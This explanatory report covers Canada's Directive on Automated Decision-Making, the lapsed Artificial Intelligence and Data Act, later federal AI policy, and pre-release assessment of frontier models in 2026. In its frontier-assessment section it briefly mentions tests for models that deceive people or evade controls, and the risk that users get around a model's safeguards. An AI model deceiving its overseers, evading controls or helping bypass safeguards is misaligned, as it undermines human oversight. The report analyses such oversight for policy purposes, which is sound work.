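The penalties for breaking the directive come from the Framework for the Management of Compliance, which applies to all Treasury Board policies. Bitar and colleagues explain in the third review that the framework matches the response to the severity of the breach. For minor breaches, the response might be training or an offer to work with the department. For severe ones, individuals can face financial penalties, and the Treasury Board can restrict an institution's authority.

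TBS had taken no disciplinary action under the directive by the time of that review, and there is no public sign that it has taken any since.

The lack of penalties in the early years has innocent explanations. The directive applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, when many departments were busy responding to the pandemic. Training and advice are also sensible first steps while officials are learning a rule. But a lack of penalties is weak evidence of good compliance, because someone has to find a breach before anyone can punish it.

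Removing the directive's own section on consequences probably made little practical difference, because the framework's penalties don't depend on that section. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed the removal because the section repeated the parent policy, the Policy on Service and Digital. However, the penalties are now harder to find for an official who reads only the directive.

### The attempt to add checks in 2024

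In the fall of 2024, the TBS team responsible for the directive proposed several ways to check whether departments were complying. Before launch, a senior official would approve a summary explaining how the system was fair, effective and transparent, and how it met the directive's requirements. The department would send this summary to TBS, which would publish an annual overview on the Open Government Portal. The Chief Information Officer of Canada would be explicitly required to monitor how departments implemented the policy. Departments would also have to record clients' complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to fix problems.

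Over the winter, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) dropped the main checks, rejecting both the summary and the annual overview in its report on the consultations. Part of the opposition came from within TBS, on the grounds that the Chief Information Officer has no power to monitor compliance under the framework and that each deputy head is responsible for monitoring their own department.

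This is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 instructions for the AIA, in which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still describes the Chief Information Officer's office as responsible for "overseeing departmental compliance" with the directive. The 2023 text supports the narrower view, since it made the Chief Information Officer responsible for guidance, maintaining the questionnaire and working with other governments, but not for checking on departments. In practice, "overseeing" seems to mean answering questions and commenting on drafts when departments ask.

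The table shows what happened to each proposal, as far as the public documents allow.

| Proposal from 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Senior official approves the AIA before publication | Adopted |
| Approved summary of compliance goes to TBS before launch | Rejected |
| TBS publishes an annual overview | Rejected |
| Chief Information Officer monitors implementation | Apparently rejected, for lack of authority |
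| Department records complaints, unexpected effects and overrides | Probably adopted |

The evidence for the last row is the clause numbering. The duty to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus was clause 6.3.6 in 2023 and is clause 6.3.8 in the current instructions, so two new clauses were probably added ahead of it. One is a clause on human rights that TBS announced after the consultations. The other would be the duty to record complaints and overrides, which the draft placed in the same part of the directive.

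The current instructions also mention a second reporting clause, 6.5.2, which the 2023 text didn't have. In the draft, this clause covered the summary to TBS. Since TBS rejected the summary but planned to update the reporting requirements, the final clause is probably milder. The instructions suggest using it to help schedule reviews of the AIA, which would fit a duty to report after launch.

#### Whether the summary would have helped

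Some participants in the consultations argued that publishing a summary of compliance reports doesn't improve compliance. They have a point, since an official who approved a generous AIA could approve an equally generous summary. Departments were also worried about the extra work.

But the summary would have given TBS a list of systems about to go live, with a named official responsible for each. TBS could then have noticed when a department launched a system without publishing an AIA or a peer review. It now relies largely on departments to come forward. The annual overview would have given Parliament and journalists a number to track each year, even if they doubted some of the claims behind it.

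It also matters that 29 of the 50 institutions that commented were federal, and that many of these would have had to write the summaries. Eight others were civil society groups and two were universities. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reports general agreement that accountability needed strengthening, though evidently not on how to do it.

Some people asked for an independent body to regulate or oversee the directive. TBS made no change but said it would consider the idea in a later, broader policy update. It also put off requirements to have systems independently reviewed and to consult clients before using a system, as well as an evaluation of how the AIA calculates its scores.

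#### Systems that no safeguard would make acceptable

The directive does not forbid any type of system, whatever its score, but a level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval. The fourth review included a proposal to define unacceptable uses in related policies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's examples included taking police action against people based only on a predicted probability of crime, and inferring someone's emotions to judge their skills without human oversight.

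The proposed list of prohibited uses was the only one of the review's seven themes to get a mixed reception. Most people agreed that the government should rule out some uses, but some found the list too restrictive and others too general. TBS decided to consider aligning the list with the practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, and to put it in an appendix to a different directive. A clear ban would be easier to enforce than many of the existing duties, because an auditor would only have to show that a department had used a system for a forbidden purpose, not judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

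### A new digital agency

The government is reorganizing responsibility for its technology. On 3 September 2026, it created a new agency to improve government services, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026). The agency will combine Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's IT, with "selected functions" from TBS and two other departments, according to the official description quoted in Governance Matters' *Implementing AI in Government* (2026).

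It isn't clear whether the team that looks after the directive will be among those functions. If it moves, it would gain colleagues who know how the systems work and may hear about new projects earlier. But it would belong to an organization whose success depends on launching digital services quickly, which would make it awkward to tell a department to wait.

### Who could audit the directive

No government-wide audit of compliance with the directive appears to exist. TBS periodically reviews the directive to decide whether to change its rules, and Teresa Scassa criticized an early review for paying too little attention to how the directive had worked in practice. An audit would start with actual systems and check whether each department had followed the rules.

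Several bodies could do at least part of this:

- **Internal auditors** work inside departments and can see documents that outsiders can't. But they report to the deputy head, who is also responsible for the department's compliance.
- **The Auditor General of Canada** reports to Parliament and can compare departments with each other. This office is probably the best placed to carry out a government-wide audit.
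- **The Privacy Commissioner** enforces privacy law. In 2021 the Commissioner found that the federal police had broken the Privacy Act by using Clearview AI's face-matching tool. The finding didn't depend on whether the directive covered the tool.
- **The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency** can examine the security activities of any department. Because the directive excludes national security systems, the agency would have to measure most of them against other rules.

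The directive's exclusion of agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, was removed less completely than originally proposed. After the consultations, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) decided to keep the section on who is covered and clarify the exemptions for these offices, because some participants wanted to protect their independence. That concern is reasonable, since an auditor who examines TBS's rules shouldn't need TBS's permission to use software.

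The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to be ready to provide documentary evidence for their AIA answers on request, so an auditor could take 20 published AIAs and ask for that evidence. If a department said it had a documented process for testing bias, the auditor could ask to see the document, the date of the last test and the results for each group. When a department uses proprietary software, it must keep the right to let outside parties examine the system.

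Ontario has a similar rule for its own use of AI, and in May 2026 its Auditor General, after an audit, reported gaps in the bias testing of an identity verification system. Bias matters here because if the system fails more often for one group, people in that group may have trouble getting a service they are entitled to.

One provincial audit doesn't show how common such gaps are in federal departments. But they would be hard to detect there, because the federal questionnaire doesn't require test results and nobody outside the department has to review the tests again after launch.

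### What courts look at

A person who can't enforce the directive may still be able to use it as evidence. Canadian courts sometimes consider a department's own rules when they judge its decisions. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada relied partly on the immigration department's guidelines when it found that an officer had unreasonably refused a woman's request to stay in Canada. The guidelines weren't law, but they helped show what a reasonable officer would have considered.

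A second argument relies on *Agraira* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that when a public authority sets out a clear procedure for a decision, people can have a legitimate expectation that the authority will follow it. The doctrine doesn't guarantee a particular result. An applicant could argue that the directive provides for an explanation after a refusal and that the department didn't give one. This argument would be harder to make about a missing AIA, because the AIA assesses the whole system and isn't a step in any one person's application.

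The Federal Court has shown little interest in the software itself. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit objected to the department's use of the Chinook software. The court found that an officer had made the decision, and that the question was whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had played a part. The court did not rule on the directive, but the same approach would make many breaches of the directive irrelevant in court.

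That approach is sensible when the problem shows in the decision. If the officer didn't consider a bank statement, a judge can see this in the file and send the case back, whether software hid the statement or the officer overlooked it. The approach works badly when the problem shows only across many cases. Suppose a sorting tool sends too many eligible people from one country to the slower queue. An officer may later refuse some of them for reasons that look adequate on paper. A judge who reads one file at a time can't see that the tool treats a whole group differently, and neither can the applicant. Monitoring and audits are much better suited to finding that kind of harm.

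### Internal rules or a statute

The basic legal objection to the directive is that the government checks its own compliance. People affected by a system have no right to demand an AIA, and no independent body can order a department to stop using a system because it lacks an AIA. A statute could create both that right and a body with that power.

The best argument for keeping the rules internal is that the government can change them without passing a bill. After the third review, it gave new systems only six months to adjust to the amended rules. The fourth review began in summer 2024 and led to a new text in June 2025. TBS has also added dozens of questions to the AIA over the years. Parliament would hardly have found time to debate each addition, and a law from 2019 might well have contained nothing useful about generative AI.

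That speed has limits. The government took four years to extend the directive to its own employees, even though internal reviewers had warned of the gap. Flexibility also makes the rules easy to weaken. TBS needed no vote in Parliament to propose ending the release of source code or to reject its own team's plan for compliance summaries.

The two approaches could be combined. A short statute could require a system to be assessed before it is used, set the penalties and create an independent office to check compliance, while TBS kept the questionnaire and detailed safeguards in a directive that it could update. The office would need legal power to ask for evidence, but it wouldn't need to be large. About 30 AIAs had been published by late 2025, so a small team could read them all within a year and spend the rest of its time looking for systems that should have had one.

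## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and why it failed

Canada tried to put AI assessments into a statute, though for companies rather than government departments. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which the government tabled on 16 June 2022. The other two parts would have rewritten the privacy law for businesses and set up a tribunal for privacy cases. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, so it lapsed.

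### What companies would have had to do

AIDA mainly covered "high-impact" AI systems that companies sold or used in trade between provinces or countries. The law firm Blakes described these systems as "yet-to-be-defined", because the government planned to define them in regulations after the bill passed. The bill defined AI systems broadly. The definition quoted by another firm, AHBL, covered technology that uses machine learning or a similar technique on data about human activities to generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions.

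The ministry explained the duties in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. It released this document on 13 March 2023, nine months after tabling the bill, according to Thompson (2023), in *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*. Companies responsible for a high-impact system would have had to:

- identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output before making the system available
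- monitor whether their measures worked
- keep records to show that they had complied
- publish a description of the system
- notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

Each company's share of these duties depended on its role. In the companion document's example, a university researcher publishes a new model and has no duties, because the work isn't commercial and a model alone isn't a complete system. Firm A trains the model on its own data and sells the result as a high-impact system, so it has to test the system and tell buyers about its limits. Firm B runs the system in its own business, so it has to check that this use is appropriate, monitor the system and publish the description. If someone is hurt, Firm B is liable only if it neglected its own duties.

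The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual (*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, 2023, a copy marked up by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall). Damage to an election or public debate would have been hard to fit into that definition.

Biased output meant an unjustified difference in treatment on a ground that human rights law prohibits, such as race or sex. Some differences could be justified. A lender could consider income, for example, even though income is correlated with race and gender, but it could not use a system that strengthened the correlation or used postal codes as a stand-in for race.

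### Enforcement and penalties

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry would have enforced the Act, with support from a new AI and Data Commissioner in the same department. The minister could have ordered a company to hand over records, undergo an independent audit, or stop using a system that posed a risk of imminent harm.

The bill proposed three kinds of penalty, including administrative fines and prosecution for regulatory offences. The regulator could impose administrative fines directly, but only after the government had written regulations to create them. A company charged with a regulatory offence could defend itself by showing that it had taken due care. The bill capped fines for breaking the main duties at C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

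The third kind was for crimes. AIDA would have made it a crime to use personal information in an AI system while knowing that someone had obtained it illegally. It would also have criminalized releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about this, if the harm then happened, and releasing a system to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss. Companies would have faced fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals could have gone to prison.

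The Government of Canada planned to spend six months consulting on regulations under the bill, twelve months drafting them, three months consulting on the drafts and three months bringing them into force. If Parliament had passed the bill in December 2024, the first rules would have taken effect in about December 2026. Even then, the government intended to focus on education and voluntary compliance for the first years.

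### How AIDA differed from the directive

| | Directive | AIDA as tabled | AIDA with the 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Federal departments | Companies | Companies |
| What is covered | Systems that make or support administrative decisions, with or without AI | High-impact AI, to be defined later | Seven classes of high-impact AI, and general-purpose AI |
| Assessment before use | A standard questionnaire with a score | Risk measures, with details in regulations | An assessment of foreseeable harms, with details in regulations |
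| What the public can read | The AIA and the peer review or a summary | A description of the system | A description of the system |
| Outside review before use | From level II upward | None required by the bill itself | For general-purpose AI only |
| Who enforces it | Mostly the department itself | The minister | The Commissioner investigates and the minister can order a fix or a shutdown |
| Penalties | Internal sanctions | Fines and criminal charges | Fines and criminal charges |

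AIDA had much stronger penalties than the Directive but would have required less public disclosure. A bank could have kept its risk assessment of a lending model in its files and published only a description of the model and its safeguards, whereas the Directive requires a department with a similar system to publish its answers to the whole questionnaire.

The bill did not cover the government's own use of AI. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, explained in a guide to the amendments that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the directive already bound government institutions. The directive was a weak reason, since departments mostly check their own compliance with it. But a company that sold a high-impact system to the police or a court would still have had to meet AIDA's requirements, so a department buying such a system could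 have asked for the supplier's risk work before completing its own assessment.

### The amendments of November 2023

Champagne told the House industry committee on 26 September 2023 that the government was considering amendments. Two days later the committee demanded the drafts. He sent an overview on 3 October and the full text on 28 November, a date that Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) also records. By then the bill was 17 months old. The new text replaced most of the original duties and listed seven classes of high-impact use:

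1. decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and promotion
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order
3. biometric identification without consent, or the use of biometrics to judge behaviour or state of mind
4. moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media
5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which already had their own rules
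6. decisions by courts and tribunals about the people before them
7. police work.

The list made the bill much clearer, but some of it was very broad. Read literally, the second class covered software that sets hotel prices as well as a bank's lending model. The ministry answered that duties would be proportionate, with minimal work for low-risk uses. The list also left out self-driving cars, which the companion document had listed among the systems of interest. The cabinet could add or remove classes later, after considering how severe and widespread the harm could be and whether another law already dealt with it.

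#### Duties for general-purpose AI

The government had tabled AIDA five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the original bill had no separate duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments added some. They defined a general-purpose system as one designed for use in many fields, including fields its developers hadn't thought of. Before releasing one for the first time, a company would have had to:

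- put measures in place for the data used to develop it
- assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause
- take measures against those risks and test whether they worked
- build in features for human oversight
- describe the system's capabilities, limitations and risks in plain language
- make its best efforts to ensure that people could identify its output as AI-generated, with free software if necessary
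- have a qualified third party assess whether it had done all this.

The outside assessment went further than anything the amendments required for high-impact systems, but the company would have chosen the assessor, as a department does under the directive. The section did not require the company to publish the results or send them to the Commissioner. The draft required a third-party assessment but not a favourable conclusion. A company that released a system despite a bad assessment could still have been breaching another duty, but the regulator would have had to find out about the breach.

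After release, whoever ran the system had to keep testing the safeguards. If they had reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm, they had to investigate. If they confirmed it, or found that the safeguards didn't work, they had to report to the Commissioner and stop the system until they had fixed the problem. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry explained that this included near misses, where only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm.

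A changed system would have counted as a new one if the change created different risks, could make the safeguards less effective or made the public description inaccurate. This test is more precise than the directive's rule on "significant" modifications. For example, an update that let a chatbot make purchases would probably have required a new assessment.

#### A stronger Commissioner

The amendments moved the power to investigate from the minister to the Commissioner, who could enter business premises, copy data and test systems if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to. The minister could ask for an audit, but the Commissioner had to refuse in writing if there were no such grounds.

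The Commissioner could also order a company to explain why it thought a system wasn't high-impact. The Commissioner then had to reply, saying whether they agreed and why. The directive has no equivalent check on departments.

### The voluntary code for generative AI

In September 2023, as the committee was starting its study, the ministry launched a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. Companies that sign it commit to goals such as safety, transparency and human oversight. GCcollab, a government wiki, lists both the code and the ministry's implementation guide for managers of AI systems.

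The government could introduce the code without waiting for Parliament, and companies could start preparing for rules similar to AIDA's. But signing is voluntary, and the code sets no penalty for signatories that break their promises. The code was meant to cover the period before a law took effect, and it is still in place now that the bill has failed.

### From first reading to prorogation

The dates below come mainly from the official record of the bill, the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

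| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2022 | The government tables Bill C-27 |
| 4 November 2022 | Second-reading debate begins |
| 24 April 2023 | The House approves the bill in principle and sends it to committee |
| 26 September 2023 | The committee holds its first meeting on the bill |
| 28 November 2023 | The minister delivers the full text of the AIDA amendments |
| 26 September 2024 | The committee holds the last of its 34 meetings on the bill |
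| 6 January 2025 | Prorogation ends the session and the bill |

Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, and government bills that haven't passed lapse. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau requested prorogation on the day he announced that he would resign. The committee had not reported the bill back to the House, and it had never reached the Senate.

### Unclear terms and the case for a framework law

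The most common complaint about AIDA was that nobody could tell what it would require. In a House debate on the bill, recorded on openparliament.ca, an MP objected that it defined high-impact systems by reference to regulations that didn't exist, and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's blog post *AIDA Companion Document* mentions considerable unease among MPs and the public that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill". Another MP, also recorded on openparliament.ca, quoted an analysis in the House that called AIDA far less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act.

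The government had a reasonable defence for leaving details to regulations. Regulations are easier to update than a statute, and they can cover details that MPs lack the time and expertise to settle. The ministry also wanted the rules to align with those of Canada's trading partners, which were still changing. It pointed out that Canada regulates hazardous products and the transport of dangerous goods in a similar way, with lists that the government can amend. AIDA's history supports the argument, since a detailed law written in June 2022 would probably have been out of date by the end of that year.

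But Parliament still has to know roughly what it is approving. People largely understand the dangers that a law on hazardous products addresses, whereas MPs had to vote on AIDA without knowing whether it would cover a few dozen systems or many thousands. Champagne conceded much of this in his letter to the committee, writing that the most consistent feedback from stakeholders and parliamentarians had been a request for more clarity.

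The amendments met that request only in part. Eight of the nine paragraphs that set out what a company must do before releasing a general-purpose system still left at least some of the content to regulations. But companies would have known which kinds of system the law covered. The vague drafting therefore explains a good part of the delay up to November 2023. It explains the next 13 months less convincingly, because the committee then had a much clearer text and still didn't finish.

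### A regulator inside the ministry

Many who commented on AIDA thought it gave the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry too much power. The minister said some saw a conflict of interest because the department that would enforce the rules was also responsible for economic development. A minister trying to attract an AI company to Canada might hesitate to order an audit of it.

The Government of Canada argued that policy and enforcement had to develop together in the early years because the field was new. This has some merit, since officials who investigate real systems learn which rules work, and a separate agency might take years to pass the lesson on. But the same argument could justify keeping almost any new regulator under a minister's control, and other countries' experience with aviation and drug safety gives good reasons to separate those who promote an industry from those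 who regulate it.

The new powers that the 2023 amendments would have given the Commissioner were a real concession, but the office would have stayed in the department. Under the draft, the minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant, so a minister who did not want an independent-minded Commissioner could have kept those powers by leaving the post empty.

Placing the Commissioner inside the department probably lost AIDA some support among people who wanted AI regulation. There is little sign that this alone stopped the bill, since MPs could have amended it to move the Commissioner out of the department.

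### Consultation and opposing objections

Critics also complained that the government had consulted too little before tabling AIDA, and the official documents are consistent with this. In his letter, Champagne thanked people for their extensive feedback "since tabling C-27 in June 2022" and mentioned no earlier consultation on AIDA. According to the companion document, the government planned to hold the broad public consultation after the bill became law, including on the basic question of which systems should count as high-impact.

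The letter doesn't include the number of meetings. Counting those held after June 2022 wouldn't address the complaint, because the government had chosen the bill's structure by then. If it had consulted earlier, it might well have produced the list of seven classes before the first debate instead of a year after it.

Those who did give feedback on the bill raised different concerns. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association asked for stronger protection of privacy and equality and made 23 recommendations, which Law360 reported in *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation*. Developers worried about being responsible for what customers did with their systems. Businesses warned about the cost of following different rules in different countries, and AI researchers feared inflexible rules that would stigmatize their work.

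No version of AIDA could have satisfied everyone, but the same is true of most laws Parliament passes. The two sides also agreed on some points. A civil liberties group and a software company could both want a clear definition of high-impact systems, and most of the November 2023 amendments responded to requests of that kind. Still, the disagreements made the bill harder to amend and left it with few enthusiastic defenders when time ran short.

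### Privacy reform, delay and the end of the session

McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law* describes AIDA as part of the same bill as the government's second attempt at privacy reform. One MP agreed with a colleague that the bill was really three bills in one. At second reading, MPs voted separately on the privacy parts, which passed 205 to 109, and on AIDA, which passed 203 to 112. AIDA had a majority of about 90 votes, so being in the same bill did not cause it to lose a vote in the House.

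Putting AIDA in the same bill as the privacy provisions delayed it. The committee studied privacy first, and told the minister that it could wait for the AIDA amendments until its hearings on AI began. AIDA was also in clause 39, so a committee going through the bill in order would reach it only after the privacy provisions, and any long argument about those would delay the AI rules too. The privacy provisions had their own critics. The reading list in the Parliament of Canada record includes an article on a report by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that proposed 19 amendments to the bill and said the government should "consider withdrawing" it.

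Prorogation only partly explains why the bill failed. It killed the bill by ending the session, but the committee had last met on the bill more than three months earlier, and the bill still had to pass the rest of the committee stage, the House and the Senate. That fall, a dispute over documents about a federal green technology fund also held up most business in the House.

The earlier delays matter more. A government largely controls when the House debates its bills, and this one scheduled C-27 for debate on only six days in the ten months between first reading and the April 2023 vote. The committee first met five months after that vote. If AIDA had been a separate bill that listed its high-impact uses from the start, it could plausibly have passed well before the end of 2024.

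The government also seems to have lost interest in AIDA. After the April 2025 election, it could have reintroduced the amended text, with most of the drafting already done, but it brought back the privacy reform instead.

### Federal policy since AIDA

For about a year after the election, Canada, like several other countries, focused more on AI's economic benefits than on its dangers (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney's government launched a national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It included C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute's work informs the government, but funding it places no new duties on developers.

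Two bills followed within two weeks. On 10 June the government announced legislation to make social media and AI chatbots safer for children. On 15 June Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). According to *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026), the bill would replace the current privacy law for businesses and is part of carrying out the strategy. Over the summer it was still waiting for its second-reading debate.

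Bill C-36 would give people rights concerning automated decisions and allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, the same maximum AIDA set for its crimes. But it isn't expected to take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). As a privacy law, it might help someone whose loan application a model rejected, but it would not replace AIDA's requirement to assess a general-purpose system before release.

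Bill C-36 has also revived the argument about the regulator's independence. Under the bill, a new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the privacy rules in place of the independent Privacy Commissioner. OpenMedia's campaign page, *Fix Bill C-36*, objects that the cabinet would appoint the commission and that it would report to the AI minister, whose job includes attracting investors. The commission would be further from the minister than AIDA's Commissioner, but less independent than the Privacy Commissioner. In *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, Nichols (2026) reported from a Montreal conference in September that Solomon had promised a regulator "with teeth".

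The government also consulted on AI transparency from July to September 2026. No federal bill seems to have come out of that consultation yet.

#### International commitments

Much of Canada's recent activity on advanced AI has been international. In September 2026, Carney called for a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. That month, Canada was one of 20 countries to urge stronger oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In October, it agreed with the United Kingdom to share information on the risks of frontier AI and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

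Canada then joined the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere also joined (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

At the Montreal conference, Solomon called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing" but didn't directly answer a question about whether AI poses an existential risk. He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in safe AI development by LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who was on the same panel, warned that a few Silicon Valley companies could use regulation to keep out competitors. He wanted rules based on current technology and what people can foresee in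 the near future.

International work makes sense for Canada because its residents use many models from foreign developers. By sharing evaluations with Britain, Canadian officials could learn about dangerous capabilities that they would have trouble finding alone. But if they found a serious problem, they would have no power like the one proposed in AIDA to order a company to stop offering the system.

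Provinces have begun to legislate on narrower problems. In November 2026, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*). The province calls it Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI. The amended AIDA had proposed national rules on the same subject three years earlier, including a requirement that a chatbot identify itself as AI whenever a person could mistake it for a human.

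## How frontier models are assessed before release in 2026

The company that builds a frontier model does most of the assessing. Developers have no common questionnaire or scoring formula like Canada's. Each large developer writes its own safety policy, naming the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the results that would call for stronger protection. Before a release, the work usually goes like this:

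1. Staff test whether the model could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also look for signs that it deceives people or evades controls.
2. They compare the results with the thresholds in the company's policy.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, or they can't rule that out, the company adds safeguards. It might block certain requests, limit who can use the model or protect it better against theft.
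4. The company publishes a system card, a technical report on the tests, the results and the safeguards.

The biological tests in an earlier system card from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, include long virology tasks and "uplift trials", which compare how well people do a task with the model's help against how well others do it without. The card also covers red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. One round involved the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models.

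Comparing such results with a threshold takes a lot of judgment. If a model helps biology students finish a laboratory protocol faster, the company still has to decide whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The company making that decision also wrote the threshold, can amend it, and may lose sales if it delays the release.

Lawmakers have mostly built on this practice instead of replacing it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

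### An example: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic explained in the system card that it split the release because of the model's powerful capabilities, and described the tests it ran before deployment.

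Separating Fable from the product for Anthropic's partners makes sense if Fable's safeguards hold. Both products use the same model, so anyone who gets around those safeguards has much of what Anthropic meant to keep for its partners. The strength of the safeguards therefore matters as much as the test scores.

Anthropic later corrected the card. The card had described a change to the grading of one benchmark, BenchCAD, but Anthropic ran the tests behind the published scores before making that change. The mistake was small and unrelated to dangerous capabilities, but an outside reader could hardly have found it.

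An outside research centre in Norway examined the system card in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre studied how transparent and verifiable the documents were and didn't test the models. Its review was narrower than those done by Canadian peer reviewers, who see internal documents before launch.

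Then, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to make sure it complied. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

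The government used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic had already tested Fable 5 and published the results when customers lost access to it for almost three weeks. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

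Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with the same division. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that the new model was better at coding, knowledge work, and mathematical and scientific reasoning, and again described the evaluations it ran before deployment. Only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1 directly, but every Claude Enterprise customer can buy a security product that uses its capabilities.

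### The European Union's AI Act

The EU probably has the most demanding rules in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, so they may have to do so before training ends.

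The developer must then evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and a report on each model explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They send the report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can show that it is as safe as one already assessed or can't find qualified evaluators. Companies publish only summaries, and only where doing so would help reduce the risks.

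OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The EU does not require a model to be approved before release. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

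### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require developers to hire any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

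*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

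New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

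Illinois now has a frontier law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may go further. In November 2026 it published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described these proposals as sweeping.

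### Testing by government institutes

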